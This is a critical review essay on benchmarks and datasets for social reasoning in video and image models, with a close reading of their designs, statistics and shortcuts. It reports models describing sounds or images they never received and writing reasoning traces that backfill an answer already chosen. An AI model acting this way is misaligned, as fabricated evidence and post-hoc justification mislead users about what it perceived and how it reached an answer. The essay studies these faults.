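Mathur and colleagues measured human accuracy by having two Prolific annotators per video choose the answers. The annotators were right 85.3% of the time, compared with 74.4% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 71.0% for GPT-4o. The best open model, LLaVA-Video, scored 62.9%, and VideoChat2 scored 26.2%, about the same as guessing.

Nobody appears to have published results for newer models on the same questions. The *Social Genome* project page links to a public leaderboard but lists only the original seven models. The closest substitute is *Social Caption*, from the same laboratory, which uses a different portion of Social-IQ 2.0, with 943 questions about 145 videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.1% on those questions when given transcripts, compared with about 85% for people.

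The two sets of questions may be about equally hard, since GPT-4o got 71.7% on the *Social Caption* questions without transcripts and 71.0% on Social Genome without sound. If they are, models had closed most of the gap in accuracy by early 2026. They may not have learned to watch people closely, though, because a small text-only model with transcripts reached 64.6% on the same questions, and Social-IQ 2.0 is known to contain shortcuts.

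### Knowledge and sound in the models' traces

Mathur and colleagues found that models cited less external knowledge than people did. Human traces contain about two external-knowledge steps each. The table shows the models' accuracy and how many of these steps they matched on average, with no worked examples in the prompt and with four.

| Model | Knowledge steps matched, no examples | Knowledge steps matched, four examples | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, four examples |
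|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.99 | 1.69 | 74.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 1.04 | 71.0% | 63.3% |
| LongVA | 0.32 | 0.72 | 58.3% | 54.5% |
| LLaVA-Video | 0.08 | 1.57 | 62.9% | 59.0% |

Four human examples brought Gemini most of the way to the human count. So few examples can't have taught the model much about social norms, so most of the original shortfall probably came from how it wrote and labelled its explanations. Meanwhile, accuracy fell in all four models. Mathur and colleagues suggest that human traces could help models ground their reasoning in external knowledge, but a model that cites knowledge more often evidently doesn't always use it well.

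The wording of the prompt may also have contributed, because the instruction to tag each step as visual, vocal or verbal, "or external knowledge", reads like a choice of one label. If a model wrote "she steps back, which shows surprise" and tagged the step "visual", it would not count as using external knowledge, whereas a human step could have both tags.

A similar difference in instructions affects two other comparisons. Model traces were longer than human ones, but the instructions asked people for five to ten steps "if applicable", and the models' prompt left out that qualifier. Human traces were also more hierarchical, in that people combined small observations into intermediate conclusions and reasoned from those. Mathur and colleagues see this as a mark of human social reasoning. It may be, but the instructions told people, and not models, to build up from low-level observations.

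The vocal tags are even less trustworthy. Of the models tested, only Gemini processed sound. LongVA, which received no audio, nevertheless cited a woman's "tone suggesting frustration" after describing her face as dissatisfied. It presumably used background knowledge that dissatisfied faces go with frustrated voices, and it presented the result as something heard. LongVA did this often enough that, with no examples in the prompt, it matched more of the human vocal steps than any other model, including Gemini. A modality tag on a model's trace therefore records the kind of evidence the model named, which may be evidence it never received. Researchers have found the same behaviour with missing images.

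### Short traces and long ones

Mathur and colleagues suspected that models do worst on questions that depend on implicit cues and contextual knowledge. To test this, they used short human traces as a proxy for such questions, reasoning that an inference that takes a person only one step is probably immediate and draws on implicit knowledge. In support, they report that external knowledge appears in the first step of 53% of one-step traces, 33% of five-step traces and 20% of ten-step traces. Models were less accurate on the questions with short traces. Gemini's accuracy rose from 70% on the shortest group to 80% on the longest, and LLaVA-Video's rose from 58% to 80%.

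The percentages don't support this reading well, because they cover only the first step, which in a one-step trace is the whole trace. Annotators were instructed to open with low-level observations, so we would expect external knowledge to be rare in the first step of a ten-step trace even if the other nine steps were full of it. A better comparison is between one-step traces, 53% of which contain external knowledge, and all steps, where the share is 51%. The single steps are therefore hardly richer in knowledge than the rest. Ten-step traces must also be rare, since they are more than three standard deviations longer than average, so the 20% figure for them may come from a handful of cases.

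The difference in accuracy could have more mundane explanations. A scene with many clear cues gives annotators more to write about and models more evidence to use. Some annotators may also write more than others, and each of them covered all the questions on two videos. A more direct test would use the tags to compare a model's accuracy on questions with many and few knowledge steps, among traces of the same length. Mathur and colleagues do not report this comparison.

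### Explanations written after the answer is known

Highlighting the correct answer in yellow is probably the most serious weakness in the design. An annotator might watch the gift clip and think the host was bored, then see that the marked answer is that the host thinks it more polite to open the gift later. Asked to explain that answer, the annotator might write, "In some cultures people wait to open presents." This is true and relevant, and a checker would accept it, but it played no part in the annotator's first interpretation of the scene.

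This could happen fairly often, since people who had to choose for themselves got 14.7% of the answers wrong. If the trace writers were about as good, then in roughly one trace in seven the writer is defending an answer they would not have picked. Knowing the answer could also distort the share of knowledge steps, because it is easy to come up with a general statement about people that supports a given answer, while a cue has to be in the video, where checkers can look for it. I suspect this inflates the knowledge share, but the effect could go the other way if annotators went back to look for cues they had missed.

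Mathur and colleagues considered this problem. In four rounds of pilot work, they tried the task with and without the correct answer and found that showing it did not change the detail, structure or coherence of the traces. They give no figures for this, and these three qualities are not the ones most at risk, because an explanation written to fit a known answer can still be detailed, orderly and coherent. Evidence that annotators cited the same cues and tagged the same share of steps as knowledge, with or without the answer, would address the objection better.

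Models can do the same thing. Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*, call it "answer-driven backfilling", in which a model justifies an answer it has already settled on. They worked with written stories rather than video, and found that models' final answers were right more often than the reasoning behind them was sound. To address this, they reward a model during training for good intermediate steps as well as for the right answer. The program that scores the steps agreed with human experts on 87.5% of a sample of 200 comparisons, but it learned what good steps look like from reference explanations that another model had also written with the correct answer in front of it.

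The Social Genome prompt encouraged backfilling, because it asked for the letter of the answer and then for "the reasoning steps you took to get to this answer". A language model produces its text in order, so steps that come after the letter can't have influenced it. The scores are consistent with this. With no worked examples, Gemini scored 74.4% with a reasoning trace and 75.6% without one, and GPT-4o scored 71.0% and 72.1%. Traces did seem to help GPT-4o by 4 to 6 points when the prompt contained four or more examples, but with two examples it scored 11 points lower with traces than without.

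*Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* (de Vries, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. An existing system, HumanOmniV2, had learned to summarise a video, reason about it and then answer. De Vries and colleagues trained the same base model on the same questions to give only the letter of its answer. This model matched or beat the reasoning systems on three benchmarks. A model evidently doesn't need to write out its reasoning to reach the answer, though a written trace can still be a fair account of the evidence for it.

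A convincing trace also doesn't show that the answer is correct. Mathur and colleagues' raters judged every sampled trace from Gemini and GPT-4o to be valid, sixteen in all if the sample was evenly split. Given the two models' accuracy, the chance that all sixteen led to the right answer is about 0.2% under random sampling. The raters therefore almost certainly approved some traces that led to wrong answers. Approving them wasn't a mistake, because "valid" meant only that the steps fitted together logically.

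Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that people and models may not be able to fully explain in words why they reached an inference, and they suggest studying the models' internal computations as well. The traces are therefore better evidence of how people justify social inferences than of how they make them.

### How reliable the knowledge tag is

It isn't entirely clear who decided which steps contain external knowledge. The printed instructions describe a single drop-down menu, headed "Modality", which would have let annotators choose only one of visual, vocal, verbal and external knowledge. But the caption under the instructions mentions separate columns for modality and external knowledge. The shares also add up to 139%, which is impossible with one choice per step, so the finished data must contain a second tag. If the annotators saw only the printed menu, the checkers must have added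 many of the "yes" marks for external knowledge afterwards.

That would matter less if different people had tagged the same steps and agreed, but neither the preprint nor the final version gives an agreement figure for the external knowledge tag on the human traces. The published kappa of 0.60 is for the multiple-choice answers, and means two people picked the same option about 70% of the time, assuming the correct letters were evenly spread. The kappas of 0.87 to 0.94 are for the quality ratings of model traces.

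Another figure, 98% for correct tags, does include external knowledge, but it comes from the 48 model traces. A trace counted as correct if it contained no tagging errors, so 98% corresponds to 47 of the 48 traces. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, had supplied most of the tags for three of the six models. Some of the perfect marks went to Video-ChatGPT with sixteen examples in the prompt, a setting in which it produced little but repeated words and letters. The 98% is therefore almost no evidence of how consistently people apply the external knowledge tag to their own reasoning.

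A kappa for the human tags would be useful because the rule leaves many cases unclear. If "high five" counts as external knowledge, an annotator might wonder whether "hug", "smile" or "shrug" does too. The tag divides the steps almost evenly, so lopsided ratings would not distort its kappa. In the preprint, Mathur and colleagues planned to keep the human traces offline so that models could not train on them. This is sensible, but it makes it harder for anyone else to tag the steps again and measure agreement.

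Even if the annotators agreed perfectly, they could all have missed the same assumptions. All of them lived in the United States. Mathur and colleagues say that collecting data across languages and cultures was outside the scope of their study, and they add in the preprint that social norms can differ across them. People are most likely to tag an assumption as knowledge when they realise they are making one, and an assumption that everybody around them shares is easy to miss. For example, an annotator who has only ever seen people open presents straight away might write "the host ignores the gift" when a host puts one aside unopened, and tag that as a visual cue.

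## Datasets that record the observation and the inference separately

Social Genome's annotators wrote each step as a whole, such as "the host ignores the gift", and the step was then tagged. Other datasets have separate fields for what is visible and what it suggests. An annotator would have to split "ignores" into something like "a wrapped box lies on the side table" and "the host is not interested in it", which should make it harder to record an assumption as an observation. Separate fields also let a tester check both a model's clue and its conclusion.

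### One field for the clue and one for the conclusion

*The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes* (Hessel, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) presents Sherlock, an early and very large dataset of this kind. Abduction is reasoning from incomplete evidence to the most plausible explanation. Sherlock contains 363,000 pairs of a clue and an inference, written about 103,000 photographs and film stills. A clue is a short literal description of part of an image, with one or more boxes drawn around that part. An inference is a conclusion that isn't immediately obvious from the image. For example, one annotator wrote the clue "people wearing nametags" and inferred that the people didn't know each other.

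The 266 annotators all passed a qualifying round and a training round. For each image they wrote three to five pairs, and for each pair they described a clue, drew a box around it and wrote what they inferred from it. The instructions encouraged them to go beyond what the image literally showed while staying within real-world expectations. The annotators also rated their confidence, calling 31% of their inferences "definitely" true, 51% "likely" and 18% "possibly". Other workers checked 17,000 pairs and found 97.5% acceptable. Nobody could ask the people in the photographs whether the inferences were true, so "acceptable" means only that they were reasonable.

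Sherlock separates the observation from the inference but does not record the background knowledge that connects them. In an early round, seventy workers described a bedroom with action figures on the bed, and many concluded that it belonged to a boy, citing the figures. Their clue was accurate, but the conclusion depends on an unrecorded belief about which children own which toys. VideoNorms, a later dataset of American and Chinese clips, records the norm as well as the evidence.

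VisualCOMET, a 2020 dataset that covers some of the same film stills, has a different problem. Its annotators could watch short clips from before and after each still, but the model did not receive these clips. The annotators wrote what had probably happened before the still, what might happen next and what the people intended. For example, a still might show the host lowering the gift onto the table. An annotator who has seen the host run to a smoking pan in the next few seconds writes that the host wants to save the dinner. A model that gives a different answer has not necessarily misread a cue or applied a wrong norm, because its input did not include the decisive cue. Sherlock avoids this problem by showing annotators and models the same image.

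### What models could do with Sherlock in 2022

Hessel and colleagues set three tasks. Their best model was a version of CLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image but doesn't generate text.

| Task | Best model | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the original inference for a boxed region among about 1,000 | 33.4% | not measured | 0.1% |
| Match an image's inferences to its boxes | 87.2% | 92.3% | 30.0% |
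| Rank plausible inferences as human raters do (rescaled) | 27.1 | 42.3 | about 0 |

The ranking scores look worse than they are because the rescaling subtracts 50 percentage points from the accuracy and doubles the result. Before rescaling, the model ranked two inferences in the same order as a human rater about 64% of the time, and people agreed with each other about 71% of the time.

The matching score overstates the model's ability. A version that received only the position and size of the boxes, on a blank image, still matched 57.3% correctly, presumably because large boxes go with conclusions about the whole scene. Its lead over guessing was nearly half that of the best model. When the model had to choose among 100 boxes proposed by software, its accuracy fell to 40.6%.

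Background knowledge alone was also fairly useful. A text-only model that received the annotator's written clue, but no image, scored 19.3 on the ranking task. The rest of the scene evidently helped too. From "chipped paint and rusted umbrella poles", the model inferred that the area was in disrepair, while the annotator, who could see a beach, had concluded that nobody took the furniture in at night.

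These scores come from models several generations old, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. Also, only 36% of a sample of 150 Sherlock clues were about people. Newer datasets apply the same idea to video of social situations and test models that can write their own descriptions of a scene.

### When a model fills in the fields

Writing observations by hand is slow. Shen and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write them for OmniSocialBench, which has 118,000 training examples and 800 test questions. The first prompt asks for observations only, with times where possible. The model may record that a speaker looks away, pauses and speaks in a flat voice, but not that the speaker is being sarcastic. Further prompts ask the same model to label each question by the main kind of reasoning it requires (direct perception, temporal, causal, mental state, social norm or sarcasm), the source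 of the evidence, and how much of the clip is needed to answer it. Finally, the model writes an explanation that may cite only the recorded observations.

Extracting the observations first is a limited safeguard because the observation prompt already contains the question and the correct answer. Social Genome's yellow highlighting has the same weakness. The automatic check discards an example if the explanation ends in a different answer from the original, but the model can pass by copying that answer from its prompt.

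People then checked the observations, labels, explanations and answers for all 800 test questions. Shen and colleagues don't report how often two checkers agreed. They break accuracy down by a label that only the test questions have, not by kind of reasoning, so we can't compare accuracy on direct perception with accuracy on social norms. In the table, "implied meaning" covers sarcasm, teasing and hints, and CogniRoute is the model they trained on their own examples.

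| Model | Social norm | Goal of an action | Mental state | Implied meaning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.4% | 20.1% | 19.0% | 18.6% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27.5% | 47.7% | 43.3% | 41.8% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.3% | 36.8% | 60.0% | 43.9% | 44.1% |
| CogniRoute | 58.1% | 66.4% | 60.2% | 55.7% | 59.4% |

The general-purpose models seem weakest on norms, but their scores are questionable. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores can't come from the full test. It got a third of the norm questions right, but the other models' scores imply 160 such questions, and 160 isn't divisible by three. The smallest set that fits all of its figures has 84 questions, nine of them about norms. If every question has four options, as a printed example does, GPT-5.4 did worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with the answer format or the scoring rather than with its grasp of norms.

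Even with better numbers, one label per question would leave out much of what the question tests. For example, the answer to why the host puts the gift on the table is that the host thinks it more polite to open it later. The question is about a cause and the answer is a belief about politeness, so "causal", "mental state" and "social norm" would all be defensible labels. A model also has to notice that the wrapping paper is intact. If the label is "social norm" and the model answers that the host has already opened the gift, a perception error lowers its score for norms. Social Genome's step tags could at least show that the trace went wrong at a visual step.

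### Where models fall behind people

Asking separate questions about the observation and the inference on the same clip avoids some of this. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) does so in NEST, a benchmark of 1,208 clips, each about 12 seconds long, of young children, most of them with caregivers. Annotators watched without sound and worked in a fixed order. They identified the people and checked who was looking at what, then noted ages, place and activity, then described actions with start and end times. They decided whether one action was a reaction to another only after these steps. On a sample of 64 clips, four annotators' agreement on age and shared attention was 0.66 to 0.86 on a measure similar to kappa.

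The questions follow the same levels. "Behaviour" includes questions such as whether two people are looking at each other at a given second, and "interaction" covers reactions, their causes and consequences.

| | Context | Behaviour | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.1% | 92.4% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 88.5% | 73.7% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.6% | 69.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, no video | 54.8% | 35.4% | 42.0% |

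Most of the gap between models and people already appears at the level of behaviour, where it is 19 points for Qwen and 23 for GPT-5 mini, although Huynh and colleagues describe a collapse from basic recognition to higher-order reasoning. Deciding whether two people are looking at the same toy takes very little social knowledge, so errors in observation seem to cause much of the gap.

About a fifth of the clips contain no reaction. For example, a caregiver might hold out a toy while the child keeps looking elsewhere. These clips test whether models report a reaction just because one would be normal. Models also missed many real reactions. With the video, they detected on average only 54–57% of those between an adult and a child, and 39–40% of those between two adults or two children. Huynh and colleagues suspect that models use people's ages as a rough guide to who is interacting with whom,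 which would mean they are substituting background knowledge for observation.

Models were also better at naming the cause of a reaction than the consequence of an action, while people were better at naming consequences. Qwen3.5 27B scored about 18 points higher on causes, and the gap was just as large without the video. Its advantage on causes therefore probably comes from the wording of the questions and from general expectations.

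Watching without sound prevents annotators from relying on speech, but it also removes evidence. A child who turns round because a parent called would appear to turn for no reason, and an annotator might record no reaction.

In *Read the Room*, Niu, Li and colleagues (2026) used sound and dialogue, and had experts link what is visible to what people think. In one example, a man holds out his hand, but the other person doesn't notice and shakes hands with somebody else. Embarrassed, the man puts his hand on his own head as if he had always meant to. The experts wrote each scene as a chain whose nodes are events, beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions, with links running from reasons to results. GPT-4o turned the nodes and links into 4,840 multiple-choice questions, which the experts checked. A second expert reviewed each chain and revised it with the first until they agreed, so their agreement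 doesn't show how similar two independently drawn chains would be.

In these videos, observation is the easier part. With subtitles, GPT-4o answered 89.8% of questions about events correctly but only 72.4% of those about mental states, while people scored about 93–94% on both. These results are compatible with NEST because the two benchmarks test different kinds of observation. A typical event question in *Read the Room* asks what a driver did with a chicken bone. That is much easier to answer than where two people are looking at a particular second.

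Niu and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of chains on which a model answers every question correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 86.3% of single questions correctly but completed only 36.6% of chains, compared with 92.2% and 60.5% for people. The gap, which they call a paradox of high accuracy and low consistency, arises mostly because one wrong answer fails a whole chain. Their scores imply 347 chains, or about 14 questions per chain. If all chains were that long and errors were independent, a model with 86.3% accuracy would complete 0.863¹⁴ of them, or about 13%. Gemini completed far more than that, so its errors cluster in certain chains.

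A harder set of questions, written by people, is more informative about seeing and assuming. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to people on questions that require imagining something beyond the video (68.8% against 75.0% for people), but far below them when a person's words contradicted their behaviour (48.2% against 78.8%). One would expect these results from a model that fills gaps well from background knowledge but gives too little weight to cues that contradict the dialogue.

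### Whether training on cues improves social answers

If models struggle to see who is looking at whom, training them on gaze might improve their answers to social questions in general. Kim, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *GRASP*. They used software to track the people in 46,000 clips, estimate where each was looking, and turn the results into events such as mutual gaze. They used Gemini to add gestures such as pointing and giving. From 245,000 events, they generated 290,000 questions and answers.

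They trained two open models to list gaze and gesture evidence before answering. The training rewarded correct answers and gave a smaller reward, r, for naming the right people in the reasoning trace:

r = P × (1 + R)

P is the fraction of the named people who took part in the event, and R is the fraction of participants whom the trace names. Suppose the host and guest exchange a look while two other people are in the room. A trace that names only the host and guest scores 1 × 2 = 2. A trace that names all four people scores 0.5 × 2 = 1, so listing everyone lowers the score.

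| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B, before and after | Qwen3.5-9B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP's own test | 38.3% → 50.4% | 43.0% → 52.6% |
| MMSI | 59.7% → 60.1% | 61.6% → 62.1% |
| Online-MMSI | 55.9% → 56.0% | 55.2% → 56.9% |
| TVQA+ | 71.9% → 73.2% | 70.6% → 70.9% |

The training clearly improved answers about gaze and gesture. On the other benchmarks the gains were between 0.1 and 1.7 points, and scores on some individual tasks fell. It is safer to conclude that the training did no overall harm elsewhere than to accept Kim and colleagues' claim that the skill generalises. MMSI and its online version test whether a model can identify whom a speaker is addressing, whom a pronoun refers to and which player the speaker mentions, so they couldn't show an improvement in judging feelings or manners.

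Errors in the automatic labels may have limited the benefit. On the NEST clips, two specialised gaze programs judged shared attention correctly only 63–65% of the time, compared with 93% for people. GRASP uses a different gaze program and different footage, so its labels could be more accurate.

Training on whole chains transferred further. Niu and colleagues trained an older model, Qwen2-VL-7B, on 13,000 questions that GPT-4o generated from film scripts and annotations. With reinforcement learning, its score rose from 61.5% to 68.4% on Social-IQ 2.0 and from 82.4% to 90.6% on IntentQA, a test about people's intentions. The models and tests differ too much to conclude that chains are better training material than cues. The model may also have learned from the scripts how stories usually go, which would raise its scores without improving its use of the video.

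### A correct inference from the wrong clue

Suppose a model correctly answers that the host thinks it is more polite to wait, but wrongly cites the guest's smile as evidence. It would still get full marks for accuracy. Each of these datasets could expose part of the problem.

Sherlock's raters gave an inference 3 if it was probably true and the boxed region supported it, 2 if it was probably true but another region supported it better, and 1 if it was irrelevant or verifiably wrong. The published ranking score combines these ratings, so it doesn't show how often a model attached a good inference to the wrong region. The matching task isolates the choice of region, but it starts from an inference that a person wrote. A model that can find evidence for someone else's conclusion may still have based its own on something different.

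Niu and colleagues look for models that answer a causal question correctly but get the underlying event or mental state wrong. This would catch a model that explains the host's politeness but wrongly reports that the paper was torn. But the wording of the questions weakens the test. "Why did the woman feel embarrassed?" reveals that she was embarrassed, which another question may ask the model to work out. GPT-4o scored 86% on "why" questions and 72% on mental-state questions, so some apparent inconsistencies may arise only because the causal question gave the model more information.

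GRASP checks which people a trace names. Across models, naming the right people had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, but many models reached moderate accuracy while naming several people who were not involved in the event. The measure ignores what the people did, so "the host looks at the guest" and "the guest looks at the host" earn the same reward.

The best evidence about what an answer depended on comes from a deletion test on OmniSocialBench, because it doesn't rely on the model's own explanation. Shen and colleagues removed one second of picture and sound around the moment annotated as decisive. CogniRoute's accuracy fell from 59.4% to 46.6%, whereas removing a random second lowered it only to 56.1%. The marked moments therefore mattered, but the model still answered nearly half the questions correctly without them, either from other cues or from expectation, and the test can't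 separate the two. The test also suits brief cues better than lasting ones, because deleting one second doesn't remove a cue such as a gift that stays wrapped for the whole clip.

A model that cites a different clue from the annotator's isn't necessarily wrong, either. Someone who knows Chinese etiquette might reasonably cite the guest's use of both hands rather than the box on the table. A more informative test would be to ask the model for its answer and its clue, delete that clue, and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the clue it named.

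## Tests that withhold the scene

Deleting one second of a clip shows whether a model needed that second. A blind test withholds the whole clip to measure how many questions the model can answer correctly from the wording of the test and what it learned in training.

### Taking out the lucky guesses

Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly with the clips and 60% without them. Random guessing would earn 25% either way, so the model scores 55 points above chance with the clips and 35 without them. It therefore keeps 35/55, or about 64%, of its above-chance score when the clips are removed. Comparing the raw scores (60/80) would overstate this share as 75%, because both include the 25 points expected from guessing.

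Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, call this chance-corrected blind retention:

ρ = (a_blind − c) / (a_image − c)

Here a_blind and a_image are the accuracies without and with the image, and c is the accuracy of random guessing. The correction can change the results considerably. On two image benchmarks, a small model kept 83% and 85% of its raw accuracy without the images, so the benchmarks looked about equally easy to answer blind. After the correction, the figures were 27% and 66%.

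Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, ran blind tests on six video benchmarks. Without the videos, Gemini 3.6 Flash kept 51% of its accuracy on average, but only 29% of its points above chance. The second figure ranged from 12% to 45% across benchmarks, so how well the model does without the video depends heavily on how the questions were written. Showing a black screen instead of removing the video made little difference.

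A very low blind score is also worth checking. On one of the six benchmarks, the official scoring program gave the blind model 17.3%, far below the 37.3% expected from guessing. The model had written most of its answers as letters in brackets, which the program rejected. A more tolerant program scored the same answers at 50.8%.

For videos of people, Hu and colleagues ran a blind test on 1,000 of their questions. Qwen3.5-9B scored 76.5% with all the inputs and 64.0% with only the question and options. If the questions have four options each, the model kept about 76% of its above-chance score when it had only the question and options. Adding video frames to the question and options raised the score by 9.4 points, and adding the transcript raised it by 3.0. Other benchmarks of social understanding have similar partial checks, such as the transcript-only test in VideoNorms and the text-only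 check in SIV-Bench.

### Swapping in the wrong video

Removing an input is awkward with a model that always expects one. The tester has to put something in its place, such as a grey screen or a row of zeros, and the result may depend on that choice. Accuracy may also fall just because the model has never met such an input. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, instead keep the question and answer and insert the video from another, randomly chosen example. The model still receives a real video, but one that has nothing to do with the question. The perceptual score of a modality M is the accuracy lost in the swap, divided by a scaling factor Z:

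P(M) = [Acc(all inputs) − Acc(M swapped)] / Z

Z can be the model's own accuracy, which makes the score the share of that accuracy lost in the swap. Z can also be the room for improvement over always giving the most common answer, which helps when comparing easy and hard tasks.

However, a random video can mislead a model. If a question about a host and a gift comes with footage of a tennis match, a model that relies on the video may change a correct answer because of the tennis. The perceptual score therefore combines the effect of removing the right video with the effect of adding the wrong one, and it could overstate how much the right video helped.

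Gat and colleagues applied the score to Social-IQ, the 2019 predecessor of Social-IQ 2.0. Each of its questions has four correct and three incorrect answers. In their version, a model receives one answer at a time and labels it true or false, so labelling every answer "true" gives an accuracy of 4/7, or 57.1%. Their best model with all the inputs reached 67.4%.

| Input swapped | Accuracy after the swap | Perceptual score (Z = the model's accuracy) |
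|---|---|---|
| Answer | 57.1% | 15.24 |
| Video | 64.4% | 4.39 |
| Question | 65.2% | 3.25 |

In their text, Gat and colleagues compare 15.24 for the answer with 3.25 for the video, but their table lists 3.25 for the question. The accuracies support the table, since (67.38 − 64.42) / 67.38 gives 4.39% for the video. With either figure, the answer mattered more than three times as much as the video. A classifier they trained on the answers alone reached 68.65% accuracy, slightly better than the model that also had the question and the video.

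Sentiment largely explained this. Correct answers tended to be positive, such as "The boy feels excited", and incorrect ones negative, such as "They feel uncomfortable around each other". An off-the-shelf program that rates the sentiment of a sentence scored 66.7% with no training on Social-IQ. On the earlier gift question, such a program would probably reject "the host does not care for the guest" without using any information about hosts or gifts. Gat and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difficulty of social reasoning, which makes a dataset's quality depend on its annotators' expertise.

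### Locating the fault in Social-IQ

Two years later, Guo, Li and Haffari (2023) found in *DeSIQ* that the problem went far beyond sentiment. They trained T5-small, a small language model, on the answer options without the video or question. It scored 100% on Social-IQ. On Social-IQ 2.0, which has almost entirely new questions and answers, it scored 63.35%, where guessing would give 25%.

To find the cause, Guo and colleagues kept the trained model and swapped answer options between test questions. The table gives the results for four-option questions.

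| Change to the options | Social-IQ | Social-IQ 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 63.4% |
| Correct option replaced by another question's correct option | 100% | 62.4% |
| Incorrect options replaced by other questions' incorrect options | 99.97% | 59.7% |
| Incorrect options replaced by other questions' correct options | 25.0% | 24.7% |
| Correct option replaced by another question's incorrect option | 23.8% | 23.7% |

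On Social-IQ, the model picked the "correct" option every time, even when that option came from a different question and usually no longer answered the one being asked. When all four options had originally been written as correct answers, or all four as incorrect ones, the model did no better than chance. It had evidently learned to distinguish sentences that annotators write as correct answers from those they write as incorrect ones.

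To fix the problem shown in the table, Guo and colleagues replaced every incorrect option in the training and test data with the correct answer to some other question. T5-small scored only 28.1% on the repaired Social-IQ 2.0 when given the options alone.

A redesigned version of the model still scored 57.2% when given only the question and the answer options. It could do this because the incorrect options now answer different questions. If the question is why the host put the gift on the table, and the other options are that she found the joke funny or that the two men are brothers, a model can find the match without knowing anything about the scene. Adding the video raised accuracy to 68.9%, and adding sound instead raised it to 74.1%. With neither, the model kept about 66% of the above-chance accuracy it had with sound.

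Guo and colleagues also made a version of the original Social-IQ in which the incorrect options come from the same video, so that they mention the same people. With two options per question, this cut the score of a model given only the question and options from 73.5% to 63.1%. With four options, it made no difference. They ran each experiment only once, so small gaps between these scores mean little.

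The repair makes the test less able to catch norm errors, a loss that accuracy doesn't measure. A model that applies the wrong custom might choose "The host does not care for the guest", but it has no reason to choose an answer to an unrelated question. The original fault probably also affects Social Genome, because keeping the answers to its Social-IQ 2.0 questions unreleased doesn't remove telltale wording.

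### Training a model to use the video

Another approach is to change the model instead of the test. *VEGAS* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2025) builds on Video-LLaVA, an open model that takes evenly spaced frames from a video. VEGAS instead picks the eight of 32 frames that best fit the question and puts them back in time order. Li and colleagues then trained the model further on emotional expressions and social interactions. The table shows accuracy on the unrepaired Social-IQ 2.0, and its last column applies the chance correction to the paper's figures.

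| Model | Options only | Question and options | With video | Points above chance kept without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 69.6% | 77.8% | 77.3% | 101% |
| VEGAS | 57.0% | 66.2% | 75.5% | 82% |
| VEGAS, all language-model weights retrained | 30.5% | 47.5% | 73.7% | 46% |

Video-LLaVA scored marginally lower with the video than without it. VEGAS scored 9.28 points higher with the video, which Li and colleagues present as a large improvement in its use of visual information. But its accuracy with the video was slightly lower than Video-LLaVA's. The gain appeared because VEGAS scored 11.5 points lower than Video-LLaVA without the video, so it depended more on the video but didn't answer more questions correctly.

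A low blind score should not be a goal in itself, because damaging what a model has learned about people can also lower the score, and would make the model worse at interpreting them. Li and colleagues suspect something like this happened when they retrained all of Video-LLaVA's weights and its accuracy dropped. Their open-ended test is better evidence for VEGAS, because it has no answer options to exploit. Using GPT-3.5 as the judge, they counted 46.1% of VEGAS's answers as correct, against 42.2% of Video-LLaVA's.

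Training may improve a model's accuracy with images without teaching it to look at them. Ye and colleagues trained models on geometry problems with every diagram replaced by a plain grey image, then tested them with the real diagrams. A small model improved about half as much as it did when trained on real diagrams, and a larger one improved 78% as much. An ordinary blind test, which removes the diagrams at test time, would have missed this because the models needed diagrams to apply what they had learned. Without them, even the models trained on real diagrams improved very little.

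### Describing images that were never there

Current models can answer many questions about images without seeing them, and they often don't mention that the image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro the usual instructions and questions from six benchmarks but left out the images or video frames. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. Three of the benchmarks are medical and three are general, and none focuses on social inference, so the figure may not hold for questions about feelings or manners.

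The ratio is also not corrected for guessing, and one of the medical benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, on which random guesses would be right half the time. Asadi and colleagues publish enough figures to apply the correction for three of the models on three of the other benchmarks. If we count four options per question on the general benchmark and five on the two medical ones, the models kept an average of 63% of their raw accuracy and 47% of their points above chance. The corrected figures range from 25% to 64%, which is still a lot for models with nothing to look at.

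In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images that didn't exist. On average, the models gave confident visual details more than 60% of the time. When they were also instructed to rely on the visual evidence, most gave such details in 90–100% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro reported 98 people in a missing photograph of a crowd. Asked about a tissue slide they hadn't been shown, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, each with suitable anatomical detail. LongVA similarly cited a woman's tone of voice without receiving any audio. A model's fluent description of a host's warm smile is therefore poor evidence that it detected one.

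#### Why an instruction to guess lowers the score

Testers often run blind tests by telling the model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess. The questions and options were identical, so the wording must have changed how the model used the information it had.

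They suggest that when a model is told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the plain content of the question. Without that warning, it carries on as it would in a normal test and describes an image that suits the question, drawing on patterns from similar questions in its training. In support, they found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on two benchmarks, as one would expect if the model had learned patterns specific to them. They acknowledge that this explanation is an inference. The comparison is also imperfect because the instruction to guess asked for a written reason too.

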